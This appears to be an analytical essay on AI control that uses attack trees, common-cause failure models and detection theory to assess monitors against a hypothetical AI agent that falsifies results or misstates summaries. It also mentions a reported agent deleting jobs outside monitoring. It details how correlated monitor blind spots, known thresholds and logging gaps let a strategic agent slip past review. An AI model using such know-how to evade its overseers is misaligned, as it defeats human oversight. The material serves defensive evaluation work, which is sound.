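Attack B works better than attack A for both kinds of attacker. A looks four times as likely to succeed only because the elite attackers have mostly used it, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. If the new defences push attackers towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double. An evaluator who pools results from strong and weak AI models could make the same mistake if the models tend to take different routes, so it is safer to report each model's success rate on each route separately.

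Brown and Cox, replying to Ezell, argue that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. This seems too strong, because in their own example Brown and Cox work out what the attacker might discover and use that to assign a probability of 0.4 to attack A if the attacker can research B. Both sides can therefore put a probability on the attacker's choice, but Brown and Cox want analysts to derive it from the attacker's aims and information instead of asking experts for it.

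Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* describes an alternative that Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley of the US Military Academy at West Point proposed in 2010. In their defender–attacker–defender model, the defender prepares, the attacker sees at least some of the preparations and chooses an attack, and the defender then responds. Parnell argues that treating the attacker's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. Their model still uses probabilities for attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks.

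That division of labour suits AI sabotage fairly well. An evaluator can measure how often an agent succeeds at a step when told to try, and how often a reviewer misses a planted falsification. The agent's choice of route is harder to measure and changes with the safeguards, so modelling it as a decision makes more sense. An analyst can also try both approaches on the same problem. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) does this for the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material.

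### Modelling the attacker's choice

In the attack–defence trees that Kordy and colleagues use, any node can have a countermeasure, which can have its own sub-goals and countermeasures. Their example is a server that can be attacked by an insider, attacked by an outsider, or stolen. A firewall counters the outsider's attack. If *x* means that the outsider's attack works and *y* means that the firewall works, this branch succeeds only if *x* AND NOT *y*. When every action in the tree works, the firewall stops the outsider, but the attacker still succeeds by either of the other two routes.

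In the falsified-result tree, software that copies the result into the summary would be a countermeasure to *d*, and the ways the software might fail would go underneath it. The tree then shows the moves open to each side, but the analyst still has to work out which ones each side would choose.

One way to do this is to treat the problem as a game in which the defender commits first. The company picks its safeguards, the agent sees them and takes its best route, and the company looks for the safeguards that make that best route as unlikely to succeed as possible:

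min over safeguards *s* of (max over routes *r* of P(harm | *s*, *r*)).

The company can also commit to choosing its checks at random. Suppose it can make one extra check per decision, of either the file or the summary, and that the check always catches a falsification in whatever it covers. If the company always checks the summary, the agent alters the file and succeeds with probability 0.04. If the company always checks the file, the agent misstates the summary and succeeds with probability 0.06. But if the company checks the summary 60% of the time and the file 40% of the time, each route succeeds with probability 0.024, and any other split would make one route more likely to succeed. This works even if the agent knows the percentages, as long as it can't tell which check is coming. An agent that tried both routes could raise its chance of success to 0.048, unless catching one falsification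 led the company to look for the other.

These games assume that the attacker knows the defences. Rios and Rios Insua work on a compromise called adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender models the attacker's decision but stays uncertain about what the attacker wants and believes. This gives the defender a probability for each choice the attacker could make. Suppose the company has halved *d* and thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent doesn't know this and still misstates the summary. The chance of harm is then 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.037, slightly below the 0.04 for an agent that knows about the change.

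An attacker may also decide not to attack at all. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (2006), assume a rational attacker who takes the most profitable route and stays at home if none is profitable. The expected profit is

−cost + *p* × (gains − π₊) − (1 − *p*) × π₋,

where *p* is the probability of success, and π₊ and π₋ are the average penalties after a success and after a failure. In one example, an attack costs $14,000, succeeds with probability 0.1 and brings in $150,000. The average penalties are $2,000 and $1,000. The expected profit is −$100, so the model predicts no attack. But if *p* were 0.101, the profit would be about +$49 and the model would predict an attack. The estimate of *p* would have to be accurate to within 1% for the prediction to mean much, and hardly any estimate of an attack's success is that accurate.

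The method is more useful for comparing safeguards. Buldas and colleagues apply it to a software company whose competitor might steal its code, using numbers changed from a real case. The most profitable attack is a burglary, with an expected profit of $319,000. Doubling the burglar's risk of being caught costs the company $1 million but only lowers that profit to $219,000. Better physical protection costs $2 million, halves the burglar's chance of success and turns the profit into a loss of $896,000. The company should buy the more expensive protection because the cheaper one would not stop the attack.

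However, the 2006 model can make a system look safer than it is because, as Jürgenson and Willemson point out in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, it lets the attacker choose only one branch at each OR gate. In their example, an attacker needs C and either A or B. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs 1,100 including penalties, and the prize is 10,000. The 2006 model gives an expected profit of 0.64 × 10,000 − 2,200 = 4,200. An attacker who tries both A and B pays for a third step but succeeds with probability 0.768, which raises the expected profit to 4,380.

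The older model can also give different answers for trees that describe the same attacks. In one case, it gave 8,000 for one tree and 6,100 for another. Jürgenson and Willemson correct both problems by checking every combination of steps that could succeed, and they prove that the attacker's profit is never lower than under the older model. The corrected method takes exponential time. Lenin, Willemson and Sari report in *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees* that it could handle at most about 20 leaves in reasonable time.

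It also assumes that the attacker starts every chosen step at once, whereas a real attacker can stop after a failure or try something else. Later models let the attacker adapt freely and calculate only an upper limit on the attacker's profit. If that limit is negative, no attack in the tree is worthwhile. A safety argument needs such an upper limit, but the limit covers only the routes that someone has put in the tree.

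An AI agent probably wouldn't weigh profits and penalties this way. Nobody knows what a misaligned agent would gain from a falsified result, or whether the prospect of retraining or shutdown would deter it. Converting everything to money hides these uncertainties. Fila and Widel (2019) instead keep the quantities separate and compare the options with a Pareto front. A company can reasonably assume that an agent bent on sabotage would prefer routes that are more likely to work, but the company shouldn't leave a route open because the penalties look high enough to deter the agent.

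### Safeguards that fail together

A common cause is a single fault that makes several safeguards fail together, and most simple calculations ignore such faults. Kordy and colleagues note in their survey that computing probabilities on attack trees requires either extra assumptions, such as that all the basic steps are independent, or a more elaborate method.

Suppose the company adds a second reviewer, and each reviewer misses 20% of falsified results. If their misses are independent, 4% of falsified results (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both. But their misses may not be independent, because the reviewers may have had the same training or may both read the summary without opening the results file.

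Reliability engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model. Let *Q* be the probability that one safeguard fails, and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause affecting all the safeguards at once. The other failures are independent. The probability that *n* safeguards all fail is then approximately

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ.

With two reviewers, *Q* = 0.2 and β = 0.5, this is 0.1 + 0.1² = 0.11, so the pair misses 11% of falsifications. That is almost three times the 4% expected if the reviewers failed independently. In the example, the chance of harm would be 0.11 × 0.44 ≈ 0.048 instead of 0.04 × 0.44 ≈ 0.018.

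| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.1001 |

Adding reviewers can't bring the miss rate below β*Q*, which is 0.1 here. A third reviewer of the same kind lowers it only from 0.11 to 0.101. Making the first two reviewers more different from each other instead, so that β falls to 0.25, would lower it from 0.11 to 0.0725.

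An analyst can add the common cause to the tree by replacing *c* with *s* OR (*r*₁ AND *r*₂), where *s* is the shared failure and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reviewers' separate failures. The minimal attacks that use the summary are then {*s*, *d*} and {*r*₁, *r*₂, *d*}. Eliminating one reviewer's separate failure blocks the second attack but not the first.

Monitors that use similar AI models could easily fail for the same reason. Two models from the same developer may have been trained on much of the same data and so accept the same falsification. Two models from different developers may still receive the same instructions or the same incomplete log. These problems need different remedies, since replacing one of the models doesn't fill a gap in the log. A human reviewer who relies on an AI-written summary of events can have the same blind spot as the monitor. A monitor that runs on the same model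 as the agent may judge the agent's work convincing for the same reasons the agent does.

A company can estimate how much its monitors' misses overlap by planting falsified results and recording which ones each monitor misses. If two monitors each miss 40 of 200 planted cases, about 8 cases should slip past both if their misses are independent, and about 22 if β is 0.5. If the misses were independent, chance would almost never produce 22 shared misses. Many developers could run such a test cheaply, and it would be more informative than each monitor's detection rate. But the planted cases have to resemble what a real agent would do, because two monitors' misses can overlap little on crude falsifications and a lot on subtle ones.

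The beta-factor model also assumes that the common cause occurs at random, but an agent that chooses its route might trigger it deliberately. Suppose the shared misses come from one kind of falsification that neither reviewer ever catches, which makes up 10% of the planted cases. An agent that picked a kind at random would get past both reviewers about 11% of the time, but one that knew about the blind spot would get past them every time. If the agent had a 50% chance of knowing, the pair's miss rate would be about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.11 ≈ 0.56. A miss rate measured on randomly chosen test cases can therefore greatly underestimate how often a strategic attacker would get past both reviewers, however many cases the company plants.

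### Optimal attackers and erratic ones

A control evaluation assumes that the agent is trying to cause harm, but the evaluator still has to decide how well to assume it chooses its route. One option is to assume it chooses the best possible route, because a safeguard that holds against that choice should also hold against worse ones. The evaluator then doesn't need to know the agent's goals or how often it would act on them, which are the hardest things to measure. The assumption is also becoming more realistic, since the newest models found a route through a test network where nobody had planted one.

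A worst-case estimate covers only the attacker options in the model, so an evaluator has to be careful about which options to include. In the falsified-result example, an agent that takes the best single route is less dangerous than one that tries every route, because the analyst has allowed the supposedly optimal attacker only one.

Worst-case analysis may instead overestimate the attacker. Lenin and colleagues argue that an ordinary attack tree assumes an "overpowered attacker" who can carry out every attack in it. They add a profile of the attacker's budget, skill and available time, and discard any attack that exceeds these limits. With the skill levels from the earlier example, a profile with a skill level of 4 would leave only {*a*, *b*, *c*}, at 0.04. The profile is separate from the description of the company's systems, so an evaluator can replace it when a new model arrives and keep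 the rest of the tree. But an outdated profile would be dangerous because it removes routes that the new model may be able to take.

Factors other than skill also limit how well an agent chooses its route. The misbehaviour in AISI's July 2026 tests came mostly from a single agent trying to finish its assigned task, which doesn't look like an attacker comparing routes and picking the best. Other agents might misbehave only in a narrow range of situations, as in Anthropic's category of context-dependent misalignment.

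Suppose an agent sabotages one release decision in 1,000, and always misstates the summary when it does. The chance of harm is 0.2 in that decision but only 0.0002 in a decision picked at random, so using 0.2 for every decision would overstate the risk by a factor of 1,000. But if companies made 1,000 such decisions with the same model, the chance of at least one harmful one would be about 18%. The average of 0.0002 would also be misleading if the agent misbehaved mainly when the stakes were highest.

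Erratic agents can also take routes that an optimal attacker would avoid, such as routes a reviewer will probably notice. A company that blocks only the attacker's best route leaves these open.

The worst-case figure is therefore better for deciding whether a safeguard would hold if an agent attempted sabotage, provided the company also checks the safeguard against less strategic behaviour. To estimate the overall risk, the company has to multiply that figure by how often an agent would attempt sabotage. It should report this frequency separately, with a wide range, because it is the least certain number in the calculation and the most likely to change with the next model.

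## How could an attack tree set a monitor's alarm threshold?

How often agents attempt sabotage affects both the overall risk and the share of a monitor's alarms that are false. If the base rate, meaning the share of all tasks that are harmful, is very low, nearly every alarm is false, even from a monitor that looks accurate in tests. An attack tree can help estimate the base rate and how much harm could still follow each step. A company can choose an alarm threshold by combining these estimates with how bad false alarms and missed sabotage would be.

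### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor flags 20% of harmful steps and 2% of harmless ones, independently at each step. Suppose also that every task has five steps, all harmful in a harmful task and all harmless in a harmless one. If a single flag raises an alarm, the monitor catches 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of harmful tasks and raises a false alarm on 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% of harmless ones.

If one task in 10,000 is harmful, a million tasks include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor catches about 67 of them. It also flags about 96,000 harmless tasks, so only about one alarm in 1,430 is for a harmful task. A task without flags is still a little over a third as likely to be harmful as a task picked at random, so the lack of an alarm isn't very informative either.

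Real tasks would probably be harder for this monitor. If only one of the five steps in a harmful task is harmful, the monitor catches 26% of harmful tasks, some of them only because it wrongly flags a harmless step. False alarms also increase with task length, and with 50 steps the monitor would flag 64% of harmless tasks.

Computer-security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Axelsson published *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper considers a small office network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are intrusive. Even if a detector caught every intrusive record, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but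 raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. The false-alarm rate therefore matters much more than the detection rate, and several detectors in the tests Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

Axelsson also doubted that people would keep responding to such alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device whose alarms were false half the time, although nobody had run the experiment in computer security. An AI reviewer wouldn't tire of false alarms as people do, so a company could have a second monitor check every alarm. If the second monitor were 50 times as likely to confirm a true alarm as a false one, about one confirmed alarm in 30 would be true. This assumes that the two monitors don't make the same mistakes.

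### The costs of the two mistakes

A company may still want to investigate alarms that are nearly always false if missing sabotage would do enough harm. Let π be the base rate of sabotage, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. The likelihood ratio, Λ, is how many times more probable an observation is if the agent is sabotaging than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds of sabotage after the observation are Λ × π / (1 − π).

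The expected cost of staying silent is the probability of sabotage times *M*. The expected cost of raising an alarm is the probability of no sabotage times *F*. The alarm is worth raising if the first is larger, which means that the odds of sabotage must be greater than *F* / *M*. Rearranging gives

Λ > ((1 − π) / π) × (*F* / *M*).

The threshold is therefore the odds against harm, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm and divided by the loss from a miss. If one task in 10,000 is harmful and the loss from a miss is 1,000 times the loss from a false alarm, the threshold is 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10.

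By this standard, the alarms from the monitor in the first example aren't worth acting on. They are only about 7 times as likely on harmful tasks as on harmless ones (67% against 9.6%), so the company would lose more to false alarms than it saved. Requiring two flags instead of one would make the alarms worth acting on. The monitor would then catch only 26% of harmful tasks, but it would raise false alarms on 0.38% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 68.

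*Introduction to Detection Theory* (Nowak, 2011) derives a more general version of the rule, in which correct decisions can also carry losses. *M* is then the damage that a correct alarm prevents, which is the loss from a miss minus the loss that remains after the alarm. An alarm that comes after irreversible damage prevents very little, so *M* is close to zero and the threshold is extremely high. Such an alarm may still be useful for investigating what happened.

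The company has to convert a suspicion score from 0 to 10 into a likelihood ratio by comparing how often each score occurs on harmful and harmless test tasks. The shares below are invented.

| Score | Share of harmful tasks | Share of harmless tasks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 40% | 90% | 0.44 |
| 4–6 | 30% | 8% | 3.75 |
| 7–8 | 20% | 1.8% | 11 |
| 9–10 | 10% | 0.2% | 50 |

With a likelihood-ratio threshold of 10, the monitor should raise an alarm at scores of 7 or more. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss, the expected loss per 10,000 tasks is about 900 units, with 700 from misses and 200 from false alarms. Without a monitor it would be 1,000 units, so even the best threshold reduces the expected loss by only a tenth.

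Suppose the analyst's estimate of the base rate is wrong by a factor of ten, which is quite possible because errors multiply along a chain. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would lower the threshold to about 1, and the monitor would raise an alarm at 4 or more, while an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would raise the threshold to about 100, and the monitor would never raise an alarm. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the first mistake increases the expected cost from 900 to 1,400 units and the second increases it to 1,000. But if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the analyst estimates 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is about 7,200 units instead of 5,000. Errors in the cost ratio have the same effect on the threshold.

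Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied this kind of calculation to a detector similar to one from a 1998 US military test. The test network had 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions, a base rate of about 6.5 in 100,000. They assumed that a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Under that assumption, the best of the detector's five settings caught 72% of intrusions with a false-alarm rate of 0.015%, so about one alarm in four would be true. They also found that the best policy would be to ignore every alarm if the base rate were below 6.7 in 100 million, and to treat every session as an intrusion if it were above 0.71%.

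If missing a catastrophe is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the rule gives a threshold of only 0.01 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and even the lowest scores in the table exceed it. The company would want to review everything, but it probably can't, so it has to decide what to review first.

### What the tree adds

A monitor's base rate is the probability that there is something to catch, which is usually not the probability at the root of the tree. In the falsified-result example, the probability of harm is 0.088, but this already includes the reviewer's 0.2 chance of missing a falsification (*c*). To set the reviewer's threshold, the analyst has to leave out *c* and compute (*a* AND *b*) OR *d*, which gives 0.44. Using 0.088 would make the reviewer too lenient, because it would treat the reviewer's own success at catching falsifications as evidence that there are few to catch.

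The tree also shows how much harm remains possible after each step. The analyst sets the steps that have already happened to 1 and recalculates the root:

| What has happened so far | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.088 |
| The agent has write access | 0.116 |
| The agent has altered a figure or misstated the summary | 0.2 |
| The reviewer has also missed it | 1 |

The chance that a later check catches the attack reduces the expected damage from a miss. If a monitor misses an altered figure and the reviewer would still catch it 80% of the time, the expected damage is 0.2 times the full damage. If the full damage is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the monitor's threshold is 50 instead of 10. A monitor on the last step before the release decision has no later check behind it, so its threshold should be 10.

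That adjustment could be dangerous if the reviewer tends to miss the same falsifications as the monitor. Suppose the reviewer misses half of those the monitor misses. The expected damage is then half the full damage, and the threshold should be 20. The analyst therefore needs the reviewer's miss rate on cases the monitor missed, which may be much higher than the reviewer's ordinary miss rate.

An analyst could also prioritize steps by how many minimal attacks include them. This is a sensible first guess, but it ignores how probable each attack is. A step in ten attacks with a probability of 0.001 each deserves less attention than a step in one attack with a probability of 0.05. Even a step in every attack can be a poor place for an alarm. For example, the agent has to write a summary whether or not it falsifies anything, so writing one has a likelihood ratio of 1. The monitor needs to check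 something that differs between honest and dishonest work, such as whether the figures in the summary match the file.

For a limited number of reviews, the natural measure is the expected harm that each minute of reviewing prevents:

(probability that the step is harmful × chance that the review catches it × chance of harm if nobody does) / review time.

Suppose the agents make 1,000 edits to results files and write 200 summaries a month, and reviewers have 100 hours to check them. These figures are also invented.

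| | Edit to a results file | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is harmful | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Chance that a review catches it | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of harm if nobody does | 0.5 | 1 |
| Review time | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Harm prevented per review | 0.00045 | 0.0016 |
| Harm prevented per minute | 0.00009 | 0.000053 |

Reviewing a summary prevents more harm than reviewing an edit, but takes six times as long. Reviewers who check all the edits first have time left for 33 summaries and prevent about 0.50 harmful decisions a month, compared with 0.32 if they spend all their time checking the 200 summaries. If the monitor has given each item a suspicion score, the company can use the score to update the probability in the first row and rank individual items the same way.

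### Where to put the detectors

A monitor can't raise an alarm about a step it can't see. On an ordinary computer network, each device carries only part of the traffic, so a company with a limited budget has to choose which devices to watch. Noel and Jajodia use an attack graph to make this choice in *Advanced Vulnerability Analysis and Intrusion Detection through Predictive Attack Graphs*. A program first predicts every path from an intruder's starting point to the critical machines, and the company removes as many of those paths as it can. It then looks for the smallest number of detectors that together cover every remaining edge.

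Their example has five edges, which they label with Greek letters, and these are four of the places where a detector could go:

| Device | Edges it can see |
|---|---|
| Partner Internal | α, β, δ |
| Partner Border | α, δ |
| Border | α, γ, δ |
| Internal | γ, δ, ε |

Finding the fewest detectors that cover every edge is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete, so the detectors are chosen with a greedy method that repeatedly picks the device covering the most edges not yet covered. Three devices cover three edges each. The method starts with Partner Internal because β is hard to detect from anywhere else, then adds Internal, which covers the missing γ and ε. These two detectors cover every edge, and no single device does. In general, the greedy method needs at most about ln(*n*) times the smallest possible number of detectors for *n* edges, and it usually does much better.

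If a company only wants each attack to pass at least one detector, its detectors need to cover only a blocking set, not every edge. In the falsified-result example, covering *b* and *d* is enough, because every attack includes one of them. But a detector may not flag a harmful step it covers, and the set cover calculation doesn't include detection rates. With weak detectors, it is safer to cover several steps of each attack.

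An AI developer can often decide where to place monitors more easily than a network administrator can, because it can record all of an agent's tool calls in one place. Gaps are still possible, as when an agent deleted jobs on a computing cluster outside Anthropic's automated monitoring. Once the records are complete, the main constraint is reviewers' time.

Noel and Jajodia also use the graph to rank alarms. Alarms on a known path to an important machine come first, especially if few steps remain, so people have to read fewer false alarms. This would work for AI agents too, though the chance of harm from the previous table is a better measure than the number of remaining steps. But alarms on routes missing from the graph are ranked last, so a company could reserve some reviews for them.

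### Adding up evidence across steps

Several mildly suspicious steps can be strong evidence together even if none of them justifies an alarm. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this kind of problem, the sequential probability ratio test. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* explains, the tester multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations as they arrive:

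Λₙ = Λ(step 1) × Λ(step 2) × … × Λ(step *n*).

The test has two bounds. If the product reaches the upper bound, *B*, the monitor raises an alarm. If it falls to the lower bound, *A*, the monitor accepts the task as harmless. Between the bounds, it waits for another step. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the bounds are approximately

*B* = (1 − β) / α and *A* = β / (1 − α).

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, the alarm bound is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900 and the lower bound is about 0.1. Suppose a task has five steps, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their combined ratio is 3⁵ = 243, which is below 900, so the monitor raises no alarm. It would take seven such steps to pass 900.

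Whether this is a mistake depends on the costs. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a combined ratio of 243 means the task has about a 2.4% chance of being harmful. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost of silence is about 24 times that of an alarm. The cost rule sets the threshold at 10, which the combined ratio passes at the third step. Wald's formula for *B* includes neither the base rate nor the costs, so a company that picks its error rates because they sound strict can set the bound far too high. If the task ends between the bounds, the company should use the cost rule to decide whether to raise an alarm.

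Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average. The test often needs at most half as many observations as a test of fixed length. For the monitor in the first example, each flag multiplies the ratio by 10 and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.8 / 0.98 ≈ 0.82. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, the test would still need about 20 harmful steps on average to reach a decision, by Wald's approximation. In a task with only five steps, no choice of bounds can give this monitor both of those error rates.

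Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Five edits may all look suspicious because the agent is using an unusual but harmless file format. Once the monitor has seen the first edit, the other four add no evidence, so the combined ratio is 3 instead of 3⁵ = 243. When steps depend on one another, the formulas for the error rates still hold, but the right ratios are harder to calculate. The formulas for the average number of steps no longer apply.

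An attack tree helps the company decide which steps to include in the product. An agent sabotaging a task still does most of its ordinary work, and those steps look the same as they would in a harmless task, so their likelihood ratio is 1. A monitor that treats every step of a harmful task as harmful would multiply by 0.82 for each ordinary step without a flag. After twenty such steps, the product would be about 0.017, enough to cancel out one flag and most of a second. With a tree, the company can run a separate test for each minimal attack, using only that attack's steps. But the false alarms add up, so ten tests with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each could together flag up to 1% of harmless tasks.

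The lower bound in Wald's test is a poor fit for sabotage because the test ends once it accepts a task as harmless, and an agent's behaviour may change later in the same task. A company can instead keep the monitor running and reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that a long harmless beginning doesn't offset suspicious steps later. Factories use a similar method, the cumulative sum chart, to notice when a machine starts to drift. Resetting makes each step a possible new starting point, which increases false alarms. With a bound of 900, the upper limit on the chance of a false alarm in a five-step task rises from 1 in 900 to 5 in 900, or about 0.6%.

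### Steps that cannot be undone

Waiting for more evidence does little harm while the company can still undo what the agent has done. If an agent alters a results file and the company keeps old versions, an alarm two steps later is nearly as good as an immediate one. Once the company has released a product because of a falsified result, an alarm may be too late. It therefore makes sense to lower the alarm threshold just before an irreversible step.

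The cost is more false alarms. In a harmless task, the chance that the combined ratio ever reaches *B* is at most 1 / *B*, however many steps there are. This gives an upper limit for each bound:

| Alarm bound | Steps with a ratio of 3 before an alarm | Most false alarms per 10,000 harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 7 | 11 |
| 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 |

A company that lowers the bound from 900 to 100 would catch the five-step task with a combined ratio of 243. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing false alarms could take almost 17 hours per 10,000 tasks instead of just under two. With a bound of 10, it could take 167 hours. The company can limit the review time by applying the lower bound only to tasks that reach an irreversible step.

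It can also make each false alarm less disruptive. An alarm that pauses one action for a few minutes does much less harm than one that cancels a day's work, and if it does a tenth of the harm, the threshold from the cost rule also falls to a tenth. Rare and important steps, such as twenty release decisions a year, need no threshold because people can review every one.

Some evidence from physical systems suggests that thresholds should change over time. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, consider systems where early detection is essential because an intruder can cause physical damage. Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2019) later worked on the same problem and tested their method on simulated contamination attacks in water networks, where it did significantly better than fixed thresholds. Engineers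 can model the physical processes that determine when damage occurs in a water network. But which of an agent's steps are irreversible depends on what the company does with the results, so someone would have to mark those steps in the tree by hand.

### An attacker who knows the thresholds

The calculation for dividing up reviews treats the probability that a step is harmful as fixed. In that example, reviewers check every edit but only 33 of 200 summaries, so an agent that knew this would misstate summaries instead of altering files.

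Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2016), treat the choice of thresholds as a game. The defender has several computer systems, each with its own detector, and sets the detectors' thresholds first. The attacker knows the thresholds and chooses which systems to attack. If any detector on a targeted system raises an alarm, the defender stops the whole attack. The defender's expected loss is

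*D*(*A*) × ∏ *f*ₛ (over the targeted systems) + Σ *C*ₛ × *FP*ₛ(*f*ₛ) (over all systems),

where *D*(*A*) is the damage from an undetected attack on the set of systems *A*, *f*ₛ is the miss rate on system *s*, *FP*ₛ is the false-alarm rate that comes with it and *C*ₛ is the cost of investigating a false alarm. The attacker picks the set that makes the first term as large as possible.

Laszka and colleagues' simplest example has three systems. An undetected attack on one of them does 3, 5 or 6 units of damage, depending on the system, while an attack on any two or all three does 7. Adding a target therefore increases the attacker's risk of detection a lot and the damage only a little. The detectors looked for unusual sequences in programs' requests to the operating system, and the researchers measured their error rates on 4,373 normal and 747 attack recordings. Using the same threshold everywhere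 made the defender's losses at least 8% higher than with the best set of thresholds they found. In a larger example, a water network with 18 sensors, losses were at least 18% higher. Setting each threshold as if its system were the only target also did worse.

Finding the attacker's best choice is NP-hard, so the water network study used a simpler attacker that adds one target at a time. On random examples with up to ten sensors, this attacker found the best attack at least 94.9% of the time, but in the worst case it achieved only about 75% of the best payoff. A defender who assumes this simpler attacker might occasionally prepare for too weak an attack.

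They also prove that with the best thresholds, every system is a target in at least one of the attacker's best attacks. If a system were in none of them, the defender could relax that system's threshold to reduce false alarms without making any attack more attractive than the current best ones.

The same reasoning applies to the falsified result. Suppose separate checks cover the file and the summary, and each misses 20% of falsifications. The probabilities then remain 0.04 for the file route and 0.06 for the summary route. An agent that picks the better route will misstate the summary, so the company is checking the file more strictly than it needs to. It could let the file check miss 30% of falsifications without raising the agent's best chance above 0.06. If letting the file check miss 24% saves enough time to cut the summary check's miss rate to 16%, both routes will have a probability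 of 0.048, which lowers the agent's best chance from 0.06.

Relaxing only the file check to 30% is less attractive if the agent tries both routes, because its chance of success would rise from 0.098 to 0.116. The model also assumes that the detectors miss attacks independently.

The defender can also choose the threshold at random, just as it can choose at random between checking the file and checking the summary. Laszka and colleagues describe work by Lisý and others which found that a random threshold may force an attacker to use less effective attacks.

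The simulations by Nyberg and colleagues show why it is risky to tune a defence against one kind of attacker. When alerts were always right, a simple hand-written rule defended the network best. When some alerts were false or missing, one of the defenders trained with machine learning did better than the rule. But the trained defenders did much worse against an attacker that had also learned from experience. A threshold that works well on a fixed set of planted falsifications could have the same weakness.

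### Resetting thresholds for new models

A threshold also depends on how the monitor scores harmful and harmless tasks, and those scores can change with every new model. In the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

A company might not notice such a change from its own alarms. With the scores in the earlier table and an alarm at 7 or more, 10,000 tasks produce about 200 false alarms and 0.3 true ones. If a new model's harmful tasks reached a score of 7 only half as often, true alarms would fall to 0.15, but the total would still be about 200.

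Sometimes the company should raise the threshold instead of lowering it. Suppose the shares of harmful tasks in the top two rows of the table both halve, while the shares of harmless tasks stay the same. The likelihood ratio for scores of 7 and 8 falls from 11 to about 5.6, which is below 10, so the company should raise an alarm only at 9 or more. The expected cost per 10,000 tasks is then about 970 units, compared with 1,000 without any monitor, so the company would do better to spend its time improving the monitor or removing some of the agent's permissions. If the new model were instead ten times as likely to attempt sabotage, the likelihood ratio needed to justify an alarm should fall from 10 to 1. Both changes could happen at once, so the company has to measure again for each model.

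The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure, because harmless tasks are plentiful. If the monitor flags none of 3,000 harmless tasks, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. Some supposedly harmless tasks might contain sabotage, but this hardly affects the result if sabotage is rare.

Measuring the detection rate takes more work because the company has to plant the harmful tasks itself. It can plant the minimal attacks in the tree, and it should report a separate detection rate for each, since a threshold that works for altered files may not work for misstated summaries. It should also test the monitor on some attacks that it didn't use to set the threshold. Axelsson notes that in the 1998 military test, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors.
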